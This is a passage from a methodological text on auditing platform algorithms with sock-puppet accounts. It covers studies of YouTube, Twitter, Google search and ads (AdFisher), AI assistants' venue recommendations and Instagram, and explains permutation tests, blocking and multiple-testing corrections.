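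Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, which made about 500 full names per combination when paired with surnames. They found no detectable difference in how employers treated first names within a combination. If this is true of employers generally, the older hiring studies lost little by using so few names. But ranking software may treat such names differently, and spreading the same accounts over more names takes almost no extra work.

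Using many names averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't remove the class associations that many Black-sounding names share. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that researchers should concentrate on choosing stimuli that have an effect for the hypothesised reason, and that the literature on sampling many stimuli has neglected this. An auditor can do both by drawing many names from a pool matched on class.

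### Technical settings that change the result

An auditor also has to decide how a puppet behaves, and limited resources often influence that decision. YouTube accounts need phone verification, and watching long videos to the end takes thousands of hours of computer time. Chandio and colleagues tested whether the usual shortcuts affect the results.

Each puppet trained on 32 videos, then watched one "seed" video and followed the recommendations for ten steps. The training videos were either fringe material on subjects such as the flat earth, averaging 25,000 views, or popular videos on the same subjects, averaging 5.9 million. The seed video was on a different subject and was also either obscure or popular. The puppets in each comparison ran in sync.

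The table gives the average number of views, in millions, of the videos YouTube recommended. The "effect" is how much further apart two sets of recommendations were when the setting differed than when it was the same.

| Setting changed | Average views | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos: popular or fringe (popular seed) | 7.15 or 4.94 | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
| Training videos: popular or fringe (obscure seed) | 4.32 or 1.80 | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
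| Seed: popular or obscure (popular training) | 10.71 or 7.78 | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Seed: popular or obscure (fringe training) | 4.93 or 1.72 | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |
| Logged-in account or cookies only | 9.20 or 7.72 | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each training video | 7.69 or 7.84 | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) |
| Watching 50% or 25% | 12.13 or 9.55 | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) |
| Watching 25% or 10% | 14.11 or 13.59 | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.43) |

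Changing the one seed video generally had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues conclude that YouTube gives a lot of weight to whatever the user watched last. When an auditor gives a puppet an identity through its browsing, the first page it opens in the test could therefore outweigh the training. The auditor should start both identities from the same page and repeat the test with several starting pages.

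Chandio and colleagues also conclude that a browser with YouTube's cookies is as good as an account, and that puppets needn't watch videos to the end. The evidence for this is weaker. The interval for accounts against cookies runs from −0.90 to 0.99, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the 0.84 they got from replacing the whole training set. Each setting had only about four sets of recommendations, and these varied a lot. The combination of popular training and a popular seed appears twice in the table, with averages of 7.15 million and 10.71 million views. Cookies may well be good enough for studying the popularity of videos, but accounts are also useful in a discrimination audit because they can declare an age and gender.

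The number of recommendations a puppet clicks through also affects what an audit finds. The YouTube recommendations next to the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those ten steps later averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. An auditor who stopped at the first list would infer a much stronger preference for popular videos than one who kept clicking.

Differences like these may explain why audits of the same platform disagree. Chandio and colleagues point to two audits that reached opposite conclusions about the political leaning of YouTube's recommendations. The two differed in their seed videos, how much of each video the puppets watched and how they kept track of accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found that results depended strongly on the set-up.

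### How many friends, how long a session, and whose feed

When two audit designs disagree about a real platform, it's hard to tell which is closer to the truth, because nobody outside the company knows what ordinary users see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, avoided this problem by simulating a platform like Twitter. A browser extension installed by volunteers had recorded 16.7 million appearances of tweets in their feeds, along with their likes and retweets. The researchers trained a model on these records to predict whether a user will like or retweet a particular tweet. They then built two feeds for each of 6,363 real French accounts, one ordered by predicted engagement and one with the newest tweets first.

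Comparing the two feeds shows the ranking's effects. One is to show older tweets, and the size of that effect depends on how the auditor sets up the puppets.

| Simulated accounts | Median age of tweets, newest first | Median age, ranked by engagement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Following a realistic number | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
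| Reading 10 tweets per session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Reading 50 tweets per session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

A puppet that follows few accounts has few new tweets to read, so even its newest-first feed goes back several hours. An audit with such puppets would find only about half of the difference between the feeds that real users experience. The paper says both that these puppets would exaggerate the difference and that they would understate it, but these figures support the second claim. Puppets in one earlier Twitter audit followed 55 to 59 accounts, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150.

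Short sessions have the opposite effect. Ranking reduced author diversity by 40% in the top ten tweets, compared with about 30% over sessions of realistic length. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets. Earlier audits had used 15 and 50 tweets, without data to base the choice on.

The results changed most when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided the users by their politics. Most groups saw more tweets from their own side in the ranked feeds than in the newest-first feeds. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 31% fewer from President Macron's centrist party. When all users were counted together, the ranked feeds seemed biased towards the right, because they showed tweets by far-right members 70% more often and right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones.

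One exception was that far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians, in some cases twice as many. These politicians shared the far-left users' hostility to elites, a connection that a model with only a left-right scale would not have captured.

In an audit of job ads, an average over all women may also hide that a site treats mothers and childless women in opposite ways, because the two effects can cancel out. Kline and colleagues found no average difference in how often employers contacted men and women. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some favoured men and others favoured women.

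The simulation can't show how large these effects are on the real Twitter, now X, because it left out recommended tweets from strangers, counted only likes and retweets, and didn't let the algorithm learn from what users did in earlier sessions. Its amplification of politicians' tweets ranged from 12% to 108%, whereas a study by Twitter's own researchers consistently found more than 100%. The results are better used as a warning that these settings matter. Auditors can also use the paper's published distribution of session lengths, which comes from real users.

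### Measuring the outcome

The choice of measure can reverse an audit's finding, even with the same accounts and feeds. In the simulated Twitter, ranking increased far-left users' views of tweets from the far-left party LFI by 34%, but reduced the number of far-left users who saw at least one such tweet by 10%. Ranking gave some users many more of these tweets and others none. An auditor of job ads also has to choose whether to count views or people.

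Most outcomes also need some processing before researchers can count them. Pitenin listed all 4,776 food and drink venues that Google showed in two areas of Bali, and wanted to know which ones the AI assistants recommended. Pitenin then had to match the names in 2,208 answers to the list, even when the assistants used nicknames, old names or different spellings.

Pitenin tested whether a listing on Foursquare, a database of places, made assistants more likely to recommend a venue. The measure was an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a recommendation for listed venues by the odds for unlisted ones, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The preliminary ratio was 1.70, a clear advantage for listed venues. That advantage disappeared when Pitenin corrected errors in the name matching and recalculated the ratio from the same answers, which gave 0.84 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to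 1.13.

This happened because the matching software made more mistakes with venues that weren't on Foursquare. Suppose the assistants recommend 20 of 100 venues listed on Foursquare and 20 of 100 unlisted ones, and the software recognises 19 of the recommended listed venues but only 12 of the unlisted ones. The odds are then 19/81 and 12/88, which gives an odds ratio of 1.72 even though the assistants recommended both groups at the same rate.

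Software that sorts the results of a discrimination audit, for instance by deciding which job ads are for senior posts, can distort the findings even if it is accurate overall. This happens when its errors are more common in one group than in the other. If it misses more of the senior posts in fields where women work, the site will seem to show women fewer of them. Auditors should therefore check a sample from each group by hand.

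Pitenin's employer, Norly, funded the study and sells tools that help venues appear in AI answers. The Foursquare result doesn't obviously help that business, and the study was partly designed to find the opposite result.

### Languages and places that audits leave out

Most auditors work in the United States or Western Europe, and they tend to choose traits that matter in their own countries. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) started instead from a worry among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian. Members of the team had spent about eight months with 15 families in the capital, Bishkek. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian.

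Three experiments used sock puppets on computers inside Kyrgyzstan. In one, new accounts opened YouTube's homepage 232 times each in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village in a region where almost nobody is a native Russian speaker. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were equally common in Bishkek, while Russian videos were slightly more common in Kochkor, though that difference (odds ratio 1.15) just missed statistical significance. YouTube evidently did not adjust its homepage to the village's language.

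In another experiment, the researchers searched YouTube for 59 terms popular with children and 85 popular with adults, all taken from Google Trends. Most of the children's terms were in Russian, so as expected they mainly returned Russian videos. That result shows what children get, but not how much of it is due to YouTube rather than the language they search in. The researchers therefore translated every term into both Russian and Kyrgyz and ran 432 searches. With equal numbers of searches in each language, children's terms still returned more Russian videos than adults' terms did (an odds ratio of 1.51) and far fewer Kyrgyz ones (0.12). Results for terms spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", were strongly skewed towards Russian.

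In the last experiment, each puppet watched ten videos to establish itself as a Kyrgyz- or Russian-speaking child or adult, then browsed for eight steps. Each profile had between 41 and 47 runs. The Russian-speaking child kept getting mainly Russian videos, and the Kyrgyz-speaking adult mainly Kyrgyz ones. The Kyrgyz-speaking child started with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the eighth step English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. When a puppet first watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, to simulate a child using a parent's phone, Kyrgyz videos remained the most common throughout.

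The parents were right that YouTube often fails to keep showing Kyrgyz videos to a Kyrgyz-speaking child. The paper makes the stronger claim that children who signal a preference for Kyrgyz will still come across more Russian than Kyrgyz. Its browsing results don't clearly support this, since the languages it reports as overtaking Kyrgyz don't include Russian.

The persona results share a weakness with audits that use too few names. Every Kyrgyz-speaking child puppet watched the same ten videos, in varying order. If a few of those were cartoons that lead to wordless cartoons, all 47 runs would be skewed in the same direction, and adding runs wouldn't correct it. Drawing each puppet's ten videos from a much longer list would have made the comparison between children and adults more convincing.

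The outcome was also harder to measure in a smaller language. No available software could recognise spoken Kyrgyz, and titles were unreliable because YouTube translates some of them automatically, so students in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand. Two people checked each video, and a third settled disagreements.

The researchers tried to repeat the audit in Algeria, expecting to find French in place of Russian. YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers decided they didn't know enough about local concerns to interpret this. An auditor can run the same script in any country, but the categories used to interpret the results may not apply there.

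### Deciding in advance and correcting for many tests

These choices give an auditor many chances to find a difference that isn't there. If a platform treats everyone alike and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers can't see this problem if the auditor reports only the significant comparison.

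Auditors can guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. For a sock-puppet audit, the plan should fix the pool of names, the queries, the behaviour policy, the main outcome and the rules for excluding accounts that fail. Auditors can still explore, as long as they keep that work separate. Pitenin ran 544 trial queries before settling the plan and left them out of the final statistics.

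A plan has to be specific to be useful. Pitenin's plan required the software that extracted venue names from the answers to be at least 95% accurate, but didn't define accuracy. The software passed if accuracy meant the share of extracted names that were right (97.6%), but failed if it meant the share of answers for which it got the complete list right (84%, or 91.5% after corrections). Pitenin reported all three figures, so readers can judge for themselves.

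An auditor who runs many tests can make each one stricter. The Bonferroni correction, which Escher and colleagues used, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Under this correction, each of the 108 companies that Kline and colleagues judged would have needed a p-value below 0.0005 to be accused of discrimination. That keeps the chance of accusing any innocent company below 5%, but many companies that do discriminate would go undetected.

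The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with a threshold of 5% × k divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then accepts that result and all those ranked before it. Pitenin tested nine factors this way. Venues with more recent reviews seemed to be recommended more often, and the effect would have been significant if tested alone. But it ranked sixth, so it needed a p-value of 0.033 or less, and its p-value was slightly higher.

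Using a related method, Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected about one of them to be a false alarm. That error rate is reasonable for a regulator deciding whom to investigate, but a newspaper about to name a single company might want a lower one. They also had strong evidence that some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but could identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

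These corrections only deal with chance. In Pitenin's audit, venues with listed opening hours seemed to be recommended about half as often as others. The result easily survived the correction, but it came from an error in the data. Pitenin had added 70 venues to the list by looking up names that the assistants had mentioned, without requesting their opening hours. The venues with no hours on record therefore included 70 that had almost certainly been recommended.

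## Telling a real difference from noise

Corrections for multiple tests work only if each p-value is valid. To calculate a valid p-value, auditors need to know how much results vary between accounts that the platform has no reason to treat differently, and that variation is large online.

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), by Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, examined which facts about a user change Google's search results. This was hard to measure because the same search can return different results to two identical accounts. The table lists the causes of these differences and what the researchers did about each.

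| Cause | Why identical accounts differ | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Google keeps adding pages and reordering them | All accounts run the same search at the same moment |
| Location | Google infers a place from the IP address | All searches leave from neighbouring IP addresses |
| Data centre | Copies of the index in different places don't quite match | All searches go to one fixed Google address |
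| Carry-over | One search influences the next | An 11-minute wait between searches |
| Platform experiments | Google alters some users' results to see if they click more | None, but a twin account measures the effect |
| Chance | Anything else | The same twin account |

Differences in timing can look like discrimination. Hannak and colleagues compared pages of Google results using the Jaccard index, the number of results that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. It is 1 if the pages list the same results and 0 if they have none in common. Accounts searching from different US states scored 0.91 on average, and the same account searching on consecutive days scored about 0.9. So an auditor who ran a male account on Monday and a female one on Tuesday would find a gap about as large as the one between states, even if Google ignored gender.

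Websites may treat computers in the same building as if they were in different places. In one audit, researchers rented 22 machines from a single Amazon data centre in Virginia, and Google sent British results to nine of them, probably because a database listed their IP addresses in the wrong country. If the male accounts had happened to run on those nine machines, the audit would have reported a large but false gender effect.

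The researchers produced the carry-over effect by searching from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. Google returned the Boston shop along with results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. To measure how long the effect lasts, they had one browser search for "test", wait, and then search for "touring", while another searched only for "touring". When the wait was less than ten minutes, the two result pages for "touring" shared about seven results out of ten, because the first browser was also getting results about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared.

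With an 11-minute wait between searches, each account takes about a day to run 120 searches. The 11-minute figure is specific to Google in 2012. In an extended version of the paper, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) found no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo. An auditor of a job site would have to repeat the two-browser test there before deciding how long to wait.

### Using twins to measure the noise

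Hannak and colleagues included a twin in every experiment, an account set up exactly like one of the others. To test gender, they created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise, so they used it as a baseline. The male account's results differed from the female account's by no more than that baseline, and the researchers saw no sign that Google used the gender on the account. Location produced differences well above the baseline.

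The 2017 version illustrates the comparison with a side experiment in which three browsers ran the same 120 searches every day for a week. Two used Google's encrypted site and the third used the unencrypted one. Kendall's tau measures how similar the order of results is on two pages, and a value of 1 means the order is identical.

| Browsers compared | Same results (Jaccard index) | Same order (Kendall's tau) |
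|---|---|---|
| Both encrypted (twins) | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| One encrypted, one not | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The order of results falls 0.21 short of a perfect match, but the twins themselves fall 0.12 short, so encryption accounts for only about 0.09. Without the twins, an auditor would blame encryption for the whole 0.21. The twins' pages almost always listed the same results, so nearly all of the drop to 0.95 in the first column is a real effect of encryption. Hannak and colleagues concluded that noise caused more variation than encryption did, which is true of the order of results but not of which results appeared.

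"Measuring Personalization of Web Search" compared the Google results of 200 paid users with those of new accounts. Each user ran 80 searches while logged in to their own account, and two new accounts ran every search at the same moment. The real users' results differed from a new account's more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other. The paper attributes the excess, 11.7 percentage points, to personalisation. However, the real users searched the unencrypted site and the new accounts searched the encrypted one, so some of the excess probably came from that. Google also switched off some personalisation on the unencrypted site, which pushed the figure down.

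A single pair of twins is also a weak basis for a baseline. If Google had put one of the two female accounts into a platform experiment, all 120 of its searches might have been affected, which could have raised the baseline enough to hide a real gender effect. If Google had put the male account into the experiment instead, the audit might have reported a gender effect that didn't exist. Running more searches from the same four accounts wouldn't help. The auditor needs more accounts and a way to judge whether the gap between two groups of them is larger than chance would produce.

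### Why ordinary tests raise false alarms

If one group of browsers received 60 car ads out of 250 and another received 30 out of 250, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, but only if the 500 ads are independent observations. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) showed that independence is a bad assumption for Google's ads.

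The researchers had two browsers load the same *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times each, once a minute. Each browser seemed to get certain kinds of ads for a while and then switch to others. Fifty ads collected in quick succession may therefore reflect one decision by Google about which pool of ads to draw on, and provide little more information than the first few.

Browsers also affect each other's ads. Tschantz and colleagues trained a browser to look interested in cars and collected its ads, sometimes running it alone and sometimes alongside seven others. It received 37 different ads when alone and 25 when run with the others. It also received more when alone in three repeats (46 against 33, 58 against 47 and 57 against 52). The reason isn't clear, but all the browsers were drawing on the same advertisers' budgets.

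Tschantz and colleagues compared two groups of five browsers that had behaved identically, and repeated the comparison 20 times. A sound test at the 5% level should produce about one false positive in 20 comparisons. The chi-squared test produced 12. Three versions of the permutation test, which they recommend instead, produced one each.

Treating related ads as independent is the same mistake as treating 100 accounts that share a name as independent. Hannak and colleagues made it too when they used a chi-squared test to report p-values below 0.0001 for personalisation at every position on the page. Their 200 users had each run 80 searches, so the results at each position weren't independent. The gap was large enough that the finding probably stands, but the p-values overstate the evidence.

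Sweeney also used a chi-squared test in her study of arrest ads. She opened a new browser for every search, which avoids the worst of the problem. Tschantz and colleagues were more concerned that she hadn't said how she decided when to search for each name. Her study ran for a month, and if she searched for more Black-sounding names in one week and more white-sounding names in another, a change in Google's ads could have looked like an effect of race.

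### How a permutation test works

A permutation test doesn't need a theory of how Google's ads vary. It relies on the one random process that the auditor fully understands, which is their own random assignment of accounts to groups. For the job site that may treat men and women differently, it would go like this:

1. Create eight accounts that are as alike as possible. Each account counts as one observation, however many jobs it sees.
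2. Draw four of the eight at random and set them to male. Set the others to female. Nothing else may differ between the groups from then on. If a treatment involves browsing for an hour, the other group has to wait for an hour.
3. Choose a statistic, which is a single number that should be large if the site treats the groups differently. Here it is the men's average number of well-paid jobs minus the women's.
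4. Collect the results, then recalculate the statistic for every way the draw could have turned out.
5. The p-value is the share of those possible draws in which the statistic is at least as large as it actually was.

The test relies on exchangeability. If the site ignores gender, an account that saw seven well-paid jobs would have seen seven whichever label it had drawn, so the real labels are no more likely to show a gap between the groups than any other set that could have been drawn. This holds even if results come in runs or two of the accounts are in a platform experiment. The draw might put both of those accounts in the male group, but the test already counts such draws.

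In symbols, if A is the set of possible draws, s(a) is the statistic under draw a, and s* is the value the auditor actually got, then

p = (number of draws a in A with s(a) ≥ s*) / (number of draws in A)

Suppose the four men saw 8, 7, 6 and 5 well-paid jobs and the four women saw 6, 4, 4 and 3. The men's average is 6.5 and the women's is 4.25, a gap of 2.25. There are 70 ways to choose four accounts from eight, and only three of them give a gap of 2.25 or more. One is the actual draw. Another swaps the man and the woman who each saw six jobs, which leaves the gap unchanged. The third groups the accounts that saw 8, 7, 6 and 6, which gives a gap of 2.75. The p-value is 3/70, or about 0.043.

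This one-sided test suits an auditor who decided beforehand to look for a male advantage. An auditor who would have reported a gap in either direction must also count the three equally large gaps in favour of women, which doubles the p-value to 0.086.

The number of accounts limits how strong the evidence can be.

| Accounts | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
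| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Some early audits of Google's ads used only three browsers, two alike and one different. Tschantz and colleagues point out that such a test can't produce a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, no matter how many ads the browsers collect.

### Choosing the statistic

A permutation test is valid with any statistic, but a poorly chosen one will miss real effects. Tschantz and colleagues ran another 20 experiments in which five browsers visited car websites and five waited. Counting the car-related ads in each group gave a significant difference in 18 of the 20. So did a general measure of how much the two groups' ads differed, which didn't require guessing that the ads would be about cars. Counting the browsers that saw *any* car-related ad never gave a significant difference, probably because nearly every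 browser saw at least one.

The chi-squared test was significant in all 20 comparisons where there was a real difference, with p-values as low as 10⁻³³, but it was also significant in 12 of the 20 where there was none.

Trying several statistics counts as running several tests, so Tschantz and colleagues recommend using a pilot study to choose one statistic and then testing it on fresh data.

*Randomization Inference* (2024) describes tests of this kind as exact for the "strong" null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on the outcome at all. If that is true, the gender labels can't affect other accounts either, so interference between accounts can't cause extra false alarms. But an auditor may want to test the narrower hypothesis that an account's *own* gender has no effect on it, while allowing that other accounts' genders might. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*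 (2024) shows that the simple test isn't guaranteed to be valid for this kind of partial hypothesis.

Suppose the job site shows each account one fewer well-paid job for every *other* account set to male. With four accounts of each gender, a male account would lose three well-paid jobs, because there are three other male accounts, and a female account would lose four. The women would see fewer well-paid jobs, although the site never used their own gender setting. This is far-fetched, but it shows that a significant result establishes only that the gender settings affected who saw what. In most audits it's reasonable to conclude that each account's own setting made the difference, but that is a judgment about how the platform works and doesn't follow from the p-value.

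### Running for days

Eight or ten accounts are too few to detect a small effect, and an auditor may not have enough computers to run hundreds at once. Running them in batches makes time a problem again, because Monday's accounts will differ from Tuesday's regardless of gender. Blocking solves this by treating each batch as a block. The auditor randomly assigns genders separately within each block, then shuffles the gender labels only within blocks when running the test.

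Suppose an auditor can run only four accounts a day, and gets these numbers of well-paid jobs:

| Day | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9, 8 | 7, 6 |
| Tuesday | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Wednesday | 7, 6 | 5, 4 |

There are six ways to choose two accounts out of four, so three days allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 draws. Both men beat both women every day, so no other draw gives a gap as large as the real one, and the p-value is 1/216, or about 0.005.

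If the auditor had ignored the days and reshuffled all 12 accounts freely, there would have been 924 possible groupings. Sixty of them give a gap at least as large as the real one, so the p-value would have been 0.065. The gender gap is the same size in both calculations, but free reshuffling compares it with variation that includes the difference between good and bad days for jobs. It also includes groupings that the auditor's draws could not have produced, such as one in which all four of Monday's accounts are male.

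Blocking makes an audit robust to changes between batches, but it doesn't reveal whether the effect itself changed. If the site stopped using gender on Wednesday, the combined p-value could still be small because of the first two days. The auditor should also look at the gap in each block.

### AdFisher and the $200,000 jobs

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, combined all of this in a tool called AdFisher. It runs sock puppets, which the paper calls agents, and tests whether two groups of them get different ads from Google. Each agent is a Firefox browser that starts with no history or cookies. Their equipment could run ten agents at a time, so each block had ten, five per group, all on the same machine. Every agent in a block had to finish its treatment before any of them started collecting ads.

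The best-known experiment, run in May 2014, varied the gender on Google's Ad Settings page. Each agent set it to male or female, visited the 100 most popular employment websites, then loaded the *Times of India* site ten times and saved the text ads. The experiment ran 100 blocks in 45 hours and collected 43,393 ads from 1,000 agents.

AdFisher splits the data so that the researchers don't have to decide in advance which ads to count or test hundreds of ads one by one. It used the ads shown to 900 agents to train a classifier, a program that learns to predict an agent's gender from its ads. The classifier gives every ad a weight, adds up the weights of the ads an agent was shown, and predicts one gender if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. AdFisher then ran the classifier on the other 100 agents, whose ads were not used in training. The statistic for the permutation test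 is the number of those agents whose gender the classifier predicted correctly.

If gender had no effect on the ads, the classifier would be right about half the time, but it was right 93% of the time. The labels in the last ten blocks can be reshuffled in 252¹⁰ ways, or about 10²⁴. That is too many to check, so AdFisher sampled a million of them at random. The reported p-value of 0.0000053 is the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, which is what the formula gives when none of the million reshuffles does as well as the real labels.

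Judging by the classifier's weights, the two strongest predictors of a male agent were ads from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to male agents and 318 times to female agents. The more common of the two reached 402 male agents but only 60 female ones. The strongest predictors of a female agent were ads for a general job site and for a Toyota parts dealer.

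An ad for becoming a youth counsellor, which appeared 310 times and always to men, didn't fit the pattern of better jobs for men. An accuracy of 93% means that an agent's gender could usually be inferred from its ads, not that 93% of the ads differed. A single common ad can be enough to make that possible. Datta and colleagues say that the finding came mainly from the two coaching ads.

They ran five gender experiments in all, and only one was significant.

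| Experiment (2014) | Ads collected from | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, after visiting job sites | *Times of India* | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May, without visiting job sites | *Times of India* | 48% | 0.77 |
| July, after visiting job sites | *Times of India* | 55% | 0.20 |
| July, after visiting job sites and ten popular sites | *Times of India* | 56% | 0.14 |
| July, after visiting job sites | *The Guardian* | 57% | 0.12 |

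The smallest p-value stays below 0.00003 after a Bonferroni correction, so having only one significant result in five is not itself a reason to doubt the finding. But the July runs show how much the finding depended on one advertiser's campaign. In the July run that repeated the May experiment exactly, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170.

All 48 showings of the ad went to male agents, 15 in total. Datta and colleagues write that 48 was too few to be statistically significant, and that a longer experiment might have succeeded. That's true of their classifier, which they tested on only 100 agents, of whom perhaps one or two had seen the ad, but the evidence is stronger than this suggests. If gender had no effect on who saw the ad, the chance that all 15 agents would be male is at most 1 in 2¹⁵, about 1 in 33,000. The ad had already stood out in the May experiment, so the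 researchers could have planned a separate test of it for July instead of searching the July results for a significant difference.

Other AdFisher results replicated more consistently. When agents visited websites about substance abuse, Google showed them 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, and showed none to the agents that had waited instead. Nothing on the Ad Settings page indicated that Google had recorded the visits. The researchers repeated this experiment three times in July, including once on *The Guardian*'s site, and got a statistically significant result every time.

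Datta and colleagues claim that an effect exists, with a small, stated chance of being wrong, but not that the ads real users see differ in the same way, because showing that would require a random sample of users, browsers and behaviour. They also don't know whether Google or the advertiser was responsible for the gap. And they don't claim that AdFisher will find every effect, since Google might, for instance, have noticed ten browsers running from one IP address and shown them all the same ads.

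### What a null result leaves open

A significant result supports a causal claim about the accounts in the audit. In the AdFisher study, the claim is that changing the gender setting changed the ads for at least some of the agents, on one website over two days in May 2014. The p-value limits how often a sound test would raise a false alarm, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no test from outside a system can rule out false positives entirely, because a system that ignored its inputs could have happened to produce the same outputs.

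A result that isn't significant supports much less. It could mean that the platform treats the groups alike, that noise hid the difference, or that the auditors looked in the wrong place. Tschantz and colleagues first looked for their car ads on the Fox News website, which carried Google's advertising. They couldn't find any effect there and moved on to the *Times of India*.

An audit may also find no difference because it was too short. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit the 100 most popular websites among women and another do the same with those most popular among men. Google's settings page didn't show a gender for either browser until about 30 hours had passed. Google may have been using the information sooner, but an auditor who trained two profiles for an afternoon and found no difference in their ads might have been comparing profiles whose gender Google didn't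 know yet.

Hannak and colleagues tested whether Google used an account's gender, age, browser, search history and several other features, and saw an effect only from being logged in and from location. They write that their method can identify personalisation but can't rule it out, because they tested a limited set of searches and features.

An auditor can make a null result more informative by reporting which gaps the data rule out. Suppose four male accounts saw 6, 5, 5 and 4 well-paid jobs and four female accounts saw 6, 5, 4 and 4. The averages are 5.0 and 4.75, and the difference is not significant (one-sided p = 0.5). To test whether men could still have an advantage of three jobs, the auditor subtracts three from each male account's number and runs the test again. If the adjusted groups differ significantly, the data rule out an advantage of three.

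Repeating this for every possible gap gives a confidence interval. With four accounts in each group, the interval runs from the men's lowest number minus the women's highest to the men's highest minus the women's lowest. Here that is −2 to 2, with a confidence level of about 97%, assuming that gender shifts every account's number by the same amount. So the audit can't rule out that the site shows women two fewer well-paid jobs per page, out of about five. Reporting "no significant difference" would hide this.

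### One account on Instagram

Some of the most widely read tests of platforms have no comparison group. In November 2026 the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, opened a new Instagram account that followed only Instagram's own account. The group searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the videos that Instagram suggested, according to its *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (2026), published by the news site Futurism, reported that nearly the whole feed was antisemitic after less than an hour of watching antisemitic videos.

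In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026), Maggie Harrison Dupré then tried it herself by searching for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The results mixed posts about Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. Antisemitic posts reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she repeated the searches, nearly all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial.

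One account is enough to show that this can happen. It may even be decent evidence of cause, if what happened would hardly ever occur otherwise. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which earlier researchers saw an ad reading "LGBT for Obama" on a dictionary website and suspected that Google had chosen it because of their browsing. Of the 397,361 ads from Tschantz and colleagues' own experiments, only 30 contained the words "gay", "lesbian", "LGBT" or "queer", so even one such ad is noteworthy. New York came up in 2,028, so a single ad mentioning it would mean little. Most new Instagram accounts presumably don't get a feed full of praise for Hitler, so something Harrison Dupré did probably led to it.

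She writes that she only searched for a few neutral terms, but also that she tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through several accounts that shared them. The Nexus Project's account had been used to watch hateful videos. Instagram may therefore have been responding to the searches, to the taps and viewing, or to both.

Meta, which owns Instagram, told Harrison Dupré that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". Neither test measured how often ordinary users end up with such a feed, so the objection is fair on that point. It doesn't undermine the finding that a new account can get such a feed within an hour, and plenty of real people tap on posts that shock them.

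Neither test shows that Instagram treats people interested in Judaism differently from anyone else. If an account had searched for "church" or "mosque" and tapped on whatever hateful posts came up, its feed might have filled with hatred of Christians or Muslims just as fast. To find out, an auditor could open ten new accounts at the same time and randomly assign five to search for "synagogue" and five to search for "church". All ten would follow the same rule about what to tap on, and the auditor would count the posts in each account's feed that attack the religion it had searched for.

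## Separating the response to identity from the response to behaviour

Feeds and job boards keep adjusting to what their users do. A job board shows some jobs, the user clicks on a few, and those clicks influence which jobs the board shows next. This feedback loop can make two accounts see increasingly different results even if the site doesn't use the identities stated in their profiles.

Suppose a job site has only engineering and administration jobs. It starts every new account with one imaginary click in each field, then picks the field of each new job at random, in proportion to the clicks so far. The user clicks on everything. The first job is equally likely to come from either field, but if it's an engineering job, the next one has a two-thirds chance of being in engineering too. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of engineering jobs eventually settles, but it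 is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0% and 100%, so two identical accounts end up 33 percentage points apart on average.

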